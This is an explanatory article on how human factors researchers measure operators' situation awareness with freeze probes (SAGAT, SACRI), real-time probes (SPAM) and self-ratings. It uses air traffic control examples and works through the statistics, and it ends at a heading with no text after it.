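# Measuring situation awareness with freeze probes, real-time queries and self-ratings

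## Situation awareness and the ways of measuring it

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing task, what it means and what will happen next. The idea came from aviation, where flight instructors had long held that a flight goes well when the pilot "has the big picture". In *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions*, Uhlarik and Comerford (2002) describe how human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, tried to turn that intuition into something they could define and measure. The specialists wanted to use it to decide whether a new cockpit display helps, what a training course should contain and whom to select for a job. The phrase rarely appeared in print before the late 1980s, but it has since spread from cockpits to air traffic control, medicine, industrial control rooms, the emergency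 services and football.

Researchers most often cite the definition of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who published it in 1988 and built a full model around it in 1995. It has three parts, which Endsley calls levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements of a situation. Level 2 is comprehension, an understanding of what those elements mean for the person's goals. Level 3 is projection of their state into the near future. (AI safety researchers also speak of "situational awareness", but they mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for instance that someone is testing it, which is a different thing.)

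### Two aircraft on crossing routes

An air traffic controller might see two airliners on a radar screen, both at 33,000 feet. One is flying east, 80 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, and the other is flying north, 84 miles from it. Each covers eight miles a minute. The controller must keep aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, a common standard in this kind of airspace.

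At level 1 awareness, the controller notices both aircraft and their heights, speeds and directions. At level 2, the controller combines these facts and understands that the heights match, the routes cross, and neither pilot has an instruction that would keep the aircraft apart. At level 3, the controller predicts that the eastbound aircraft will reach the crossing in ten minutes and the northbound aircraft half a minute later, and that they will pass within three miles of each other between those two moments.

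A controller can make a mistake at any of these points. One might misread a label as 35,000 feet and so start with wrong information. Another might read both labels correctly but never compare them, or see that the routes cross but wrongly guess that the northbound aircraft will arrive several minutes behind. Telling these errors apart is useful because a clearer display might prevent a misread label, while a prediction tool or more training might prevent a bad guess about timing.

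The numbered levels make the model look more sequential than Endsley intended. A controller who knows that a crossing is troublesome at this hour may expect a conflict first and then look for the labels. Uhlarik and Comerford explain that Endsley also defines the concept fairly narrowly. Situation awareness covers only things that change, so it includes the current positions of aircraft but not the number of airports in the sector. It also covers only what the controller knows, not how the controller came to know it.

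To score any of this, researchers need a ground truth, which is a record or an expert judgement to check the controller's beliefs against. The radar recording is enough for level 1. Level 3 is harder because the aircraft never come close if the controller does the job properly. The correct answer to "what will happen?" is therefore what would have happened had everyone carried on as before.

A measure can also be unfair if it expects people to know things they had no way of knowing. If the northbound pilot is about to swerve around a thunderstorm and has told nobody, an expert would, with hindsight, count the storm as part of the situation, but no controller could have known about it from the screen. Richard Pew of the company BBN addressed this problem at a 1995 conference whose proceedings Garland and Endsley (1995) edited as *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*.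 He distinguished the ideal awareness that experts can work out at leisure, the awareness that a person could realistically achieve with well-designed sources of information, and the awareness that the person actually has. A gap between ideal and achievable awareness may leave room for a better design, while a gap between achievable and actual awareness comes from training or differences between individuals.

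### Being aware and doing well

The same two aircraft help to distinguish situation awareness from workload and attention. Workload is how much of the controller's mental capacity the task takes up. With twenty more aircraft on the screen, the controller may still know about the conflict but have to work much harder, while a bored controller with an almost empty screen may know very little. Attention helps people become aware but does not guarantee awareness, since a controller can look straight at both labels without registering that the heights are the same.

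Decisions are also separate from situation awareness. A controller may foresee the conflict exactly and then turn the northbound aircraft into the path of another one. Commenting on Endsley's work, the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who strongly endorses the concept of situation awareness, says the distinction between awareness and choice or action deserves discussion (Wickens, 2015, in *Situation Awareness*).

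The most damaging confusion is between situation awareness and performance. The controller may see the conflict, correctly decide to send one aircraft lower and give the instruction, but another transmission blocks the radio and the aircraft pass three miles apart. At the next desk, a colleague with an identical screen notices nothing. The northbound pilot there asks to climb to 35,000 feet to escape turbulence, the colleague agrees, and the aircraft pass with 2,000 feet between them. Judged by the outcome, the colleague did better, even though only the first controller was aware of the conflict.

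Pilots' performance can also fail to match their awareness. *State-of-Science*, a review of theories of situation awareness by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, reports the view of Adams, Tenney and Pew that a pilot can have good awareness and still fly badly because of poor motor skill or coordination. Conversely, with automation, a flight can go well even when the pilot is aware of very little. Near misses therefore depend on skill, equipment and luck as well as awareness, so counting them can be useful but doesn't measure what anyone knew.

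### Why researchers dispute the concept

In *Situation awareness*, Woods and Sarter (1991) called the concept a critical but ill-defined phenomenon. A few years later, they described the term as a label for many different cognitive processes. In 1995 the journal *Human Factors* devoted an issue to the subject, and by one count that Uhlarik and Comerford cite, nine articles in it each defined the term differently.

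A loosely defined term does little harm until somebody uses it as an explanation. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which Hartel, Smith and Prince found a lack of situation awareness to be the leading causal factor. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that such claims tend to be circular. An investigator might conclude that two aircraft came too close because the controller lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is that the aircraft came too close. Flach accepted the term as a name for a class of events, but not for a hidden state that produces errors. Grouping events this way might lead researchers to notice, for example, that many of the errors involve displays with several modes, and they could then test whether the modes cause errors. Uhlarik and Comerford reply, reasonably, that if the term only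 sorts events into groups, researchers could sort them without it.

Charles Billings of Ohio State University agreed with Flach in the opening commentary of the 1995 conference proceedings, edited by Garland and Endsley. Billings argued that diverted attention or too little time to gather data can cause an accident, but that deficient situation awareness "doesn't 'cause' anything". Sidney Dekker, who studies safety and accidents, has also objected to the circularity. He raises the moral concern that once "losing situation awareness" counts as a cause, operators can be accused of it. Dekker and a colleague cite an operator who was jailed after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness.

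Other critics think Endsley was wrong about where to look for awareness. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, place it in the whole system of people and tools. In their example, a firefighter carries a gas analyser into a building. The analyser detects toxic gas and shows that the level has passed a threshold. The firefighter reads the display and decides to get out, and the incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway and realises that the whole crew is at risk. None of the three has all the information, and on their view none needs it, since each has a different purpose. The right knowledge has only to be active somewhere in the system and reach whoever must act on it. Adding up separate scores for the firefighter and the commander would not measure this.

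Endsley replies that a display holds data and only a person can be aware of anything. On this account, the operator lacks any information that sits unnoticed on a screen. The disagreement is therefore partly about the meaning of "awareness". Stanton and colleagues say that devices have awareness at least in the sense of holding relevant information, and Endsley would hardly deny that a gas analyser does that. The more substantial disagreement is about whether to study the person or the whole system. If a controller doesn't know a flight's height but knows exactly where to find it, a test of the controller's memory records a gap, although the system as a whole may not have one.

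Endsley answers the charge of circularity by insisting that researchers measure what the operator knows separately from how the operator performs. If a researcher asks the controller about the two aircraft before anything has gone wrong, and the controller answers incorrectly, the later near miss is no longer the only evidence of poor awareness. This removes the circularity, at least in an experiment. It helps an accident investigator much less, because the investigator arrives too late to ask, so Flach's warning still holds for accident investigations.

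### Three ways of finding out what someone knows

In a freeze probe, the researcher stops the task, hides the displays and asks a set of queries, which are questions about the current situation with right or wrong answers. For example, an air traffic controller's screen goes blank without warning, and the researcher might ask which aircraft will come too close to each other if nobody gives an instruction. The standard freeze-probe method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

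Real-time probes leave the task running. The controller can still see the radar and handles traffic while answering, so nearly everyone might eventually answer correctly. The best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), therefore relies mainly on response latency, the time from a query to its answer. The assumption is that a person who knows the situation, or knows where to look, will answer sooner.

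In a self-rating, operators judge their own awareness, usually after the task. The most common form is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. The ratings have no ground truth to be compared with, and a controller who never noticed two aircraft has no reason to report missing them.

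Researchers can also measure situation awareness in other ways, such as using trained observers, tracking eye movements or asking people to think aloud, but most of the debate about measurement concerns freeze probes, real-time queries and self-ratings.

### What a good measure has to do

Uhlarik and Comerford point out that operators and researchers readily accept a measure that seems to capture situation awareness, even though it may capture something else. They suggest borrowing stricter criteria from research on mental workload, though they found that after some 25 years of work in that field, no technique met them all.

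Sensitivity is a measure's ability to detect a difference in awareness that ought to exist. If one group of controllers uses a display that draws each aircraft's predicted path, and another group uses the same display without the paths, a sensitive measure should show a difference between the groups. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell from this result whether the measure is insensitive or the paths don't help.

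Intrusiveness is how much a measurement changes the behaviour or awareness being studied. A question about two converging aircraft may itself make an air traffic controller notice them. It may also take up time the controller needed for other traffic.

Validity is the broader question of whether a measure captures what its users intend. One kind of evidence for it is convergent validity, the agreement between measures meant to capture the same thing. If freeze probes and self-ratings both reflect awareness, controllers who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. But agreement alone is weak evidence, because both measures might be following workload instead. A measure therefore also needs discriminant validity, which is independence from things it is not meant to capture. If controllers' scores drop whenever traffic gets heavier, even when they know just as much as before,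 the measure lacks discriminant validity.

Predictive validity is the strength of the relation between a measure and task performance. Awareness should help controllers keep aircraft apart, so a measure with no relation to performance would be suspect. But the blocked radio and the lucky climb show why the relation should fall well short of perfect. A score that matched performance exactly would probably be measuring performance rather than awareness.

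A reliable measure gives the same score for the same awareness. Psychologists often check reliability by testing people twice, but that is hard to do here because the situation has changed by the second test. Uhlarik and Comerford concede that a pilot is unlikely to have an identical understanding of identical circumstances on two occasions. Researchers can instead check whether people who do well on one query in a set also tend to do well on the others. But a controller may know every aircraft's height and hardly any of their speeds, and a set of queries that detects this difference will look inconsistent even if it measures the controller's awareness correctly.

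## SAGAT: freezing the task and asking questions

SAGAT began as a way of comparing fighter cockpits. Endsley first described it in a 1987 report for the aircraft maker Northrop. *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988), an aerospace conference paper, then presented it as an objective way to find out how much pilots know when they fly with a particular cockpit design. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an early comparison in which a newer avionics system with better targeting helped pilots find enemy aircraft. "Global" means that the queries cover everything the operator needs to know, including things that the new display does not improve.

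The method has since spread well beyond cockpits. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any of the other 37 tools they identified. They suggest it as current best practice, but have some concern about how easy it is to use. It takes a lot of preparation, most of it before the simulation starts.

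### Working out what to ask

SAGAT starts with a goal-directed task analysis, which works down from the operator's goals to the facts the operator needs. Without this analysis, a researcher may write queries about whatever the computer happens to record. The researcher interviews experts about the goals of the job, breaks each goal into subgoals, and lists the decisions each subgoal involves. For every decision, the researcher then asks what the operator has to notice (level 1), understand (level 2) and foresee (level 3).

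Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, did this for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They showed eight instructors at the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City replays of real incidents to jog their memories, then interviewed each for an hour and a half. Endsley and Rodgers also checked the results against videotapes of simulated traffic, because experts tend to overgeneralise about their own work.

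Much of their list is what a controller needs to spot a conflict, from altitudes at level 1 to projected separation at level 3. Other entries would be hard to guess from looking at a radar screen. A controller also needs to know whether a pilot read an instruction back correctly, how far to trust a displayed altitude, and what bad weather will do to the workload in a neighbouring sector.

Endsley and Rodgers left out fixed knowledge such as rules and procedures, in line with Endsley's narrow definition of situation awareness. They included information that controllers would like to have but that their equipment might not show, and they ignored where the information comes from. This makes the list useful for judging new equipment, since a list based on the current radar screen would favour that screen.

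Green and colleagues, writing for people who test military equipment before it goes into service, call this analysis crucial but warn that it takes considerable time and effort. Testers can sometimes reuse an earlier analysis. Endsley's handbook on the method, *Situation Awareness Measurement*, includes a database of existing queries for aviation, driving, power systems, the military and health care.

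### Writing the queries

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, turned the list for controllers into a set of queries. Twenty working controllers in Atlanta watched replays of real errors that had let aircraft come too close together. When a replay stopped, each controller received a map showing the sector's boundaries and airways but no aircraft. The controllers marked every aircraft they knew of, then gave its call sign, altitude, speed and heading and whether it was climbing or turning. They were also asked which aircraft would leave the sector within two minutes, and which pairs had lost separation or would lose it if they stayed on their assigned courses.

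An empty map is better than a printed list of flights, which would remind controllers of aircraft they had forgotten. The condition about assigned courses gives the query about pairs of aircraft a definite answer.

This study departed from standard SAGAT, however. The controllers watched replays of traffic that someone else had handled, and the replays stopped at fixed points, two minutes before the error and at the error itself. Nobody told the controllers when to expect a stop, but each saw several ten-minute replays that all stopped at the same two points, so an attentive controller could have guessed when the stops would come.

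### Running a trial

Endsley set out working rules for SAGAT in the 1995 conference proceedings. Operators first learn how to answer each query and practise in trials with frequent stops. Three to five stops are usually enough for them to get comfortable. Without practice, some of their mistakes would come from misunderstanding the questions. The researcher then tells them to do their job as usual and treat the queries as secondary.

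The freezes come at random moments, within limits. None should come in the first three to five minutes, because operators need that time to build a picture of the situation. Freezes should also be at least a minute apart, to give operators some time to get back into the task. In a 15-minute trial with three freezes, the computer might stop the traffic after 5, 7 and 13 minutes.

Endsley had found by 1988 that participants work out the pattern if freezes always follow a certain kind of event or always come at the same times. A controller who has learned that the screen goes blank shortly before a conflict can memorise the traffic just before the freeze. The blank screen can also reveal an answer, because the controller can infer from it that two aircraft are converging.

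A person entering the room can be enough to warn participants that a freeze is coming. Stephen Small of Harvard Medical School, writing in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, describes trying SAGAT in an anaesthesia simulator. The doctors quickly learned to look at the patient's monitors as soon as the investigator with the questions came in. The waveforms vanished at once, but the numbers stayed up long enough for the doctors to read them.

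With random timing, many freezes fall at quiet moments for the operator. Endsley accepts this drawback because random timing gives a fair sample, and suggests analysing busy and quiet moments separately. Some researchers choose set points instead. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness*, intensive-care teams answered 13 queries roughly five minutes into one simulated case and 26 more, in two batches, during another. Set points let researchers ask every team about the same moment in a patient's decline, but researchers must then make sure no team goes through the same case twice.

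During the freeze, the displays go blank because otherwise people could read the answers off the screen. If several people share a simulation, they all stop and restart together, and they answer without talking to each other. Small tried letting the rest of the surgical team keep working while the doctor answered, but the doctors found this distracting because they worried about what they were missing.

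The researcher sets the length of each stop beforehand and restarts the task when time is up, however many queries the operator has answered. Two minutes is a common limit, and Endsley found no harm to performance from stops of that length in her own experiments. She still suggests running half of the trials without freezes so that the researcher can check whether the interruptions changed how people performed.

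### Drawing the queries at random

Two minutes is rarely long enough to ask every query, so the computer selects a random sample at each freeze. If a researcher testing a new altitude display asked only about altitudes, the controllers would come to expect this after a few freezes and would watch altitudes at the expense of headings and weather. Their altitude scores would rise, and the researcher would credit the display with an improvement that came from the shift of attention. Endsley allows researchers to include a particular query at every freeze, provided that they mix it with a random sample of the others.

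Operators sometimes object that a query has nothing to do with what they were doing when the screen went blank. Endsley wants them to answer anyway, because thinking something is unimportant may itself be a failure of awareness. For example, a pilot may see no point in a question about a part of the sky where an enemy aircraft has just appeared. If the queries covered only the most pressing matters, operators would also learn from them where to look once the task resumes.

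Endsley and Rodgers describe a near-collision between two airliners that shows how a problem a controller neglects can become urgent. The controller knew that the airliners might conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped following the two aircraft, and did not mention them to the controller who took over. One pilot swerved at the last minute, and 24 people were injured.

Small was less sure about random queries. His informal impression was that they could make skilled doctors seem to have an incomplete picture, because the doctors could not quickly recall facts that were irrelevant at the time. If Small is right, a low score on a query about an irrelevant fact is weak evidence that an operator has lost track of the situation. This is less of a problem when comparing two displays, because the same irrelevant queries come up with both.

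Random selection also makes studies longer. Suppose the full set has 30 queries and there is time for ten per freeze. Each query then comes up in about one freeze out of three, so collecting 40 answers to it takes about 120 freezes. At three freezes per 15-minute trial, that is 40 trials for each display. If ten controllers share the trials, each spends an hour per display on simulated traffic and another 24 minutes with the screen blank.

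### Scoring the answers

The simulator records the true state of the simulation at each freeze, and this record supplies the correct answers to queries about altitudes, speeds and the like. For queries about meaning or the future that the computer can't settle, an experienced observer with access to all the information decides the answer. Endsley wants this observer to judge as someone with perfect knowledge would, so a controller can lose marks for not foreseeing something like the unannounced swerve around a storm. This has little effect on a comparison of two displays if neither showed the storm, but the score is not a measure of the controller's skill.

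An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value. Endsley gives the example of accepting a speed within 10 miles per hour of the real one. A researcher could instead record the size of each error, but then one wild guess might outweigh many good answers. The width of the band should depend on the job. A controller who is 300 feet out on an airliner's altitude may still understand the traffic, while one who is 1,000 feet out has put it at a height where it might conflict with other aircraft. Researchers should choose the band before they see the results, since its width can affect whether they find a difference between displays.

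A query that the operator sees but doesn't answer counts as wrong. Otherwise, operators could get a perfect score by answering only the questions they were sure of. Queries that the computer didn't select for that freeze are left out of the score.

Endsley encourages guessing and doesn't penalise it, because experienced operators rely on educated guesses in real decisions. A controller who hasn't checked a flight's altitude may still know roughly how high that type of aircraft usually flies. But some guesses are right by luck. If the options are climbing, descending and level, a controller who guesses at random will score about 33% on average.

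### Comparing two displays

Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design have been enough in past studies, in which the same people tried each design. Suppose a researcher asks controllers for the altitude of a particular aircraft 40 times with each of two displays. The controllers answer correctly 26 times (65%) with display A and 34 times (85%) with display B.

To test whether such a difference could be chance, Endsley suggests an arcsine transformation followed by analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing the averages of groups. Analysis of variance assumes that scores are equally scattered in every group. Proportions break this assumption because they vary most from sample to sample when the true value is near 50%, and less when it is near 0% or 100%. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale to even this out. Endsley prints it simply as the arcsine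 of the score, but the usual version takes the square root of the proportion p first:

φ = 2 × arcsin(√p)

With angles in radians, display A's 0.65 becomes 1.875 and display B's 0.85 becomes 2.346, a difference of 0.471. The variance of each transformed score is about 1 divided by the number of answers, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.224. With only two displays, the researcher can skip the analysis of variance and divide the difference by its standard error, which gives a z of about 2.1. If the displays were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, so display B's advantage is significant at the usual 5% level.

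Its advantage is narrow. Endsley also mentions the chi-square test, which compares the raw counts of right and wrong answers and gives a p-value of about 4% here. A common correction for small samples raises that to 7%, which is no longer significant.

More seriously, all these calculations treat the 80 answers as independent, as though each came from a different person. Suppose ten controllers each answered four times with each display. A controller who habitually tracks altitudes will tend to answer correctly every time, so that person's fourth answer adds less information than an answer from somebody new.

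The researcher should therefore work out the improvement for each controller, which gives ten numbers, and test whether their average differs from zero. The result can depend heavily on how the eight extra correct answers are spread:

| Where the eight extra correct answers come from | Average gain per controller | t (9 degrees of freedom) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight controllers each get one more right, and two stay the same | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.0002 |
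| Two controllers go from none right to all four, and eight stay the same | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

Both rows have 26 correct answers with display A and 34 with display B. In the top row, nearly everyone did better with display B, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the simple test suggested. In the bottom row, display B greatly improved two people's answers and made no difference to the rest, so there is little reason to expect it to help a new group of controllers much. Endsley's 1995 test of whether freezes disturb fighter pilots has the same problem, because the analysis treated 90 trials flown by six pilots as 90 independent cases.

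### Why SAGAT has no single score

Endsley's procedure counts the correct answers to each query separately. If display B raised the altitude score from 26 to 34 but lowered the heading score from 34 to 26, the total would be 60 out of 80 with both displays. A designer who saw only the totals would conclude that changing the display had no effect.

Total scores can also make sensible behaviour look like failure. In the Atlanta study, Endsley and Rodgers concluded that controllers with a high workload paid less attention to some aircraft and some kinds of information so that they could keep track of what mattered more. A total score would show that they knew less, but not that they had prioritised.

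Some researchers still use a single overall score. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 queries at six predefined freeze points, and their score was the number they got right. The level of awareness with the most queries counts the most in such a score, even if another level matters more to a pilot.

Scoring queries separately increases the risk of false positives. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated queries at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, even if the two displays are equally good. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the few most important queries in advance, or by combining queries within each level, which leaves three scores to test instead of 20.

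When queries are combined into one score, that score depends partly on which queries the computer happened to draw. Suppose that controllers answer 90% of altitude queries correctly but only 50% of queries about future conflicts. Their expected score is 78% on a batch of seven altitude queries and three conflict queries, but 62% on a batch of three altitude queries and seven conflict queries, with no change in what they know. Using computer simulations, Landry and Yoo (2012) found in *Sampling error and other statistical problems with query-based situation awareness measures* that sampling from the possible queries makes statistical tests less likely to detect a real difference, and that treating all queries as equally hard can make the results misleading. Researchers can reduce the problem and still keep the draw unpredictable by taking a fixed number of queries of each kind.

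### SACRI: asking about trends in a nuclear control room

The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), a version of SAGAT for nuclear power plants, balances its queries in this way. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø of Norway's Institutt for energiteknikk describe it in the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley. They and their colleagues developed it on a simulator in Halden, Norway, modelled on a reactor at Loviisa in Finland.

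SACRI questions are about trends, where SAGAT questions would often be about values. For example, operators might be asked about the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. They would say how the level has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes, choosing from fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease". With 35 plant measurements and three time frames, there are 105 questions. At each freeze, the operators turn away from the displays and answer 12 of these questions. A computer chooses the 12 at random but spreads them evenly over the plant's processes and the three time frames.

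Most measurements in a power plant may be steady at any given moment, so an operator who answered "same" to everything could get a good percentage without knowing anything. SACRI deals with this by using signal detection theory, which measures how well people can tell a signal from noise. If a measurement has changed significantly, reporting a change is a hit and reporting no change is a miss. If it hasn't, reporting no change is a correct rejection and reporting a change is a false alarm. Researchers also have to decide how to score an operator who reports a rise when the level is falling, since the four categories don't specify this.

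The hit rate H is the share of real changes that the operator reported. The false alarm rate F is the share of steady measurements that the operator wrongly reported as changing. SACRI combines them into a score called A', for which the usual formula, when H is at least as large as F, is:

A' = 1/2 + [(H − F) × (1 + H − F)] / [4 × H × (1 − F)]

A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. For example, an operator might answer 60 questions over five freezes, 24 about measurements that changed and 36 about measurements that didn't. If the operator reports 18 of the 24 changes, H is 0.75, and if they raise nine false alarms, F is 0.25. A' is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.5) / (4 × 0.75 × 0.75), or 0.83.

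A colleague quicker to report changes might catch 21 of the 24 real changes but also raise 18 false alarms. That is more hits, but A' drops to 0.79. An operator who always answered "same" would get 36 of the 60 questions (60%) right, with no hits and no false alarms. The formula then divides zero by zero, so researchers conventionally record 0.5.

Collier and Follesø report four small studies. In one, they ranked six members of the Halden research staff by competence beforehand, and the ranking correlated with the A' scores at a magnitude of 0.81. The scores also fell after something went wrong in the simulated plant. In another study, a licensed crew from Loviisa did better than the unlicensed Halden staff. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that SACRI measures awareness in particular, because competent people tend to do better on most tests about their plant.

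The scores for past, present and future did not correlate significantly with one another, which Collier and Follesø take as a sign that the questions measure separate components of awareness. If so, that is another reason to report the parts separately. But the analysis had only 12 sets of scores. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

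Collier and Follesø sometimes stopped a text list of alarms from updating, while a graphical overview of the alarms kept working. They expected this to reduce awareness, but the three best-qualified participants' average A' was 0.81 with the list frozen and fell to 0.62 when it started updating again. Collier and Follesø suggest that the live list and the overview together may have given these participants too much to take in. The drop may also be due to chance, because the less-qualified participants didn't show it and each score was based on only 12 questions. If five of the 12 measurements had changed, for example, noticing one more of them would have raised the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

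## SPAM: asking during the task and timing the answers

Controllers get no credit in SAGAT for knowing where to look up a fact they have forgotten. Francis Durso, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, thought this knowledge should count. Controllers don't need to memorise a call sign that is always on display, but they need to find it quickly when they want to talk to the pilot.

In 1995, Durso and several colleagues tried leaving everything in view and timing people's answers instead, starting with chess players. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, recall that understanding the current position separated good players from novices, while only questions about the future of the game separated masters from intermediate players. By 1999 they had applied the method, SPAM, to air traffic control.

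### From the call to the answer

Durso and colleagues tested 12 experienced controllers who worked as instructors in Oklahoma City. While a controller handled simulated traffic, the telephone would ring with either an ordinary work call or a researcher's question. The controller picked up when ready, and the researcher read out the question and started a timer. The radar stayed on and the aircraft kept moving. When the controller replied, the researcher stopped the timer and wrote down the answer.

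One question was "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" Another asked whether two flights would get in each other's way. *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, a guide to the technique, explains that the questions compare aircraft because controllers rarely memorise facts about one aircraft in isolation. It adds that the telephone fits into the way controllers already work. But questions about the layout of the traffic are hard to put into words, whereas a SAGAT researcher can hand over a map.

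Later researchers replaced the telephone with a "ready" prompt. In *Optimizing Online Situation Awareness Probes in Air Traffic Management Tasks* (Strybel, Minakata and colleagues, 2009), the prompt appeared in a window beside the radar display, with a sound to draw attention to it. Controllers pressed a button when they had time for a question, the question appeared, and they chose an answer by pressing another button. If a controller ignored the prompt for two minutes, the researcher withdrew it and sent the next one a minute later.

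SPAM collects answers slowly because the researcher asks questions one at a time, with a gap between them. Strybel and colleagues asked 12 questions in a 40-minute simulation, about as many as a SAGAT researcher might ask in a single freeze. Scoring also takes some care because the traffic keeps moving. An airliner flying eight miles a minute covers two miles in the 15 seconds a controller might spend on an answer, so the researcher has to check the answer against a recording of the right moment.

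### What the two times are supposed to mean

The procedure produces two times. Durso's controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the telephone and about four more to answer the question.

Researchers usually treat the time an operator takes to accept a question as a sign of workload. Operators know that their main task comes first, so they will probably let the telephone ring while several aircraft need instructions. A long wait suggests that they have little spare capacity.

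SPAM uses the time an operator takes to answer a question as a sign of awareness. The operator first accepts the question, which signals a free moment, so in theory the answer time measures only how long it takes to recall the fact or find it on the display.

A slow pick-up of the telephone could be a sign of attentiveness as well as overload. Durso and colleagues found that controllers who were slow to pick up had caught more of the errors planted in an earlier simulation. They suggest that these controllers were concentrating on the traffic and didn't want to look away. The finding is tentative because the study had only 12 controllers.

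Researchers usually time only the correct answers, because a quick guess would otherwise look like excellent awareness. This discards a lot of data. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Situation Awareness Probe Questions for Predicting Air-Traffic-Management Performance*, Miles, Vu and colleagues (2013) pooled the results of 71 students on a radar course, who had answered 71.3% of the questions correctly. The main analysis covered nine kinds of question, and the researchers had to leave out 32 of the students because they had no correct answer for at least one kind.

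Dropping the wrong answers can also make an operator who knows little look well informed. If a controller is following two aircraft closely and has lost track of the others, most of the correct answers will be quick ones about those two aircraft. The average latency will then be misleadingly good unless the researcher also reports the share of correct answers. Some lucky guesses will be fast too, which is a particular problem when questions offer only two options, as Durso's did.

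### Four reasons for a slow answer

Poor awareness can slow an operator's answer, but so can other work, a display that takes time to search, or caution.

Suppose three controllers, Ana, Ben and Carla, must each say which of two aircraft is lower. Ana and Ben know where the aircraft are, and each would need three seconds of undivided attention to check the labels. Ana has little traffic and answers in three seconds. Ben is also watching two other aircraft that are about to cross, so he can give the question only half his attention and takes six seconds. Carla has as little traffic as Ana, but she has lost track of the two aircraft in the question and needs six seconds to find them and compare their labels.

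| Controller | Undivided attention needed | Share of attention available | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 seconds | 100% | 3 seconds |
| Ben | 3 seconds | 50% | 6 seconds |
| Carla | 6 seconds | 100% | 6 seconds |

Ben knows exactly as much as Ana, but his latency makes him look no more aware than Carla. The time to accept the question might give the researcher a hint. If Ben took 12 seconds to press the button and Carla took two, Ben was probably busier. But the researcher still can't tell how many of the six seconds Ben took to answer were due to the other traffic.

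Answers seem to slow down as workload rises. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that scores on questions asked during a task correlated with both workload and SAGAT scores. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 psychology students took an average of 4.8 seconds to accept a call and 6.8 seconds to answer each question. The students who rated their workload higher also took longer to answer. In theory, workload should affect the time to accept rather than the time to answer. The paper's results section reports a significant correlation between workload and time to accept, but its discussion says there was none.

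Searching the display also takes time. In the study by Miles and colleagues, questions about distances between aircraft took 14 seconds on average, while questions about things like earlier conflicts took nine. Miles and colleagues explain that students had to look up the distances on the screen. Durso would count knowing where to look as part of awareness, but even someone who knows exactly where two labels are needs time to read them and estimate the gap between them. A researcher comparing two displays should therefore ask the same kinds of question with both.

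Caution is harder to rule out as a reason for slow answers. One controller may answer at once and be right 70% of the time, while another double-checks everything and is right 95% of the time. If researchers look only at the times, the careful controller seems less aware. Strybel and colleagues looked for this trade-off between speed and accuracy and found little sign of it. Controllers took an average of 13 seconds to answer questions that needed only a fact about the present or recent past and nine seconds to answer those that needed some understanding, but they got nearly the same share of each right (56% and 58%). However, averages for each kind of question could hide differences between careful and hasty people.

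Sometimes the pattern of answers shows that caution doesn't explain slow responses. In *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013) found that participants in a simulated submarine task answered questions about the future more slowly and less accurately than questions about the present. Extra care would have made their answers more accurate. They may have known less about the future, or those questions may have been harder to work out.

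Some people are also quicker than others at everything. This can't fully explain SPAM's results, because *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* reports that SPAM improved predictions of performance even after researchers accounted for intelligence, memory and personality.

### Waiting for a quiet moment

Letting operators choose when to take a question protects the main task and should reduce the effect of workload on answer times. But Moens and colleagues report the objection that it biases the sample of moments measured, because operators can put a question off until they are less busy.

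Suppose a controller is busy for 60% of a simulation and answers in nine seconds at busy moments and four at quiet ones. The average response time would be (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 4), or 7.0 seconds, if the controller took every question immediately, but 4.0 seconds if the controller always waited for a quiet moment.

Suppose a new display makes heavy traffic much easier to track and cuts the answer time at busy moments from nine seconds to six. With immediate answers, the average would fall from 7.0 seconds to 5.2. With deferral, it would stay at 4.0, and the researcher would conclude that the display made no difference, even though it improved performance when controllers most need help.

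Withdrawing unanswered prompts makes this worse, because researchers then get no answers from the busiest moments. Miles and colleagues withdrew each prompt after one minute. Researchers can at least report how many prompts the operators ignored and how long they took to accept the rest. If operators ignore many more prompts with one display than with another, the average answer times for the two displays come from different kinds of moments.

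Researchers could instead require an immediate answer. This would give them a fair sample of busy and quiet moments, but Ben's problem would become more common, and the questions would be more likely to interfere with managing the traffic.

### An experiment with 21 novices

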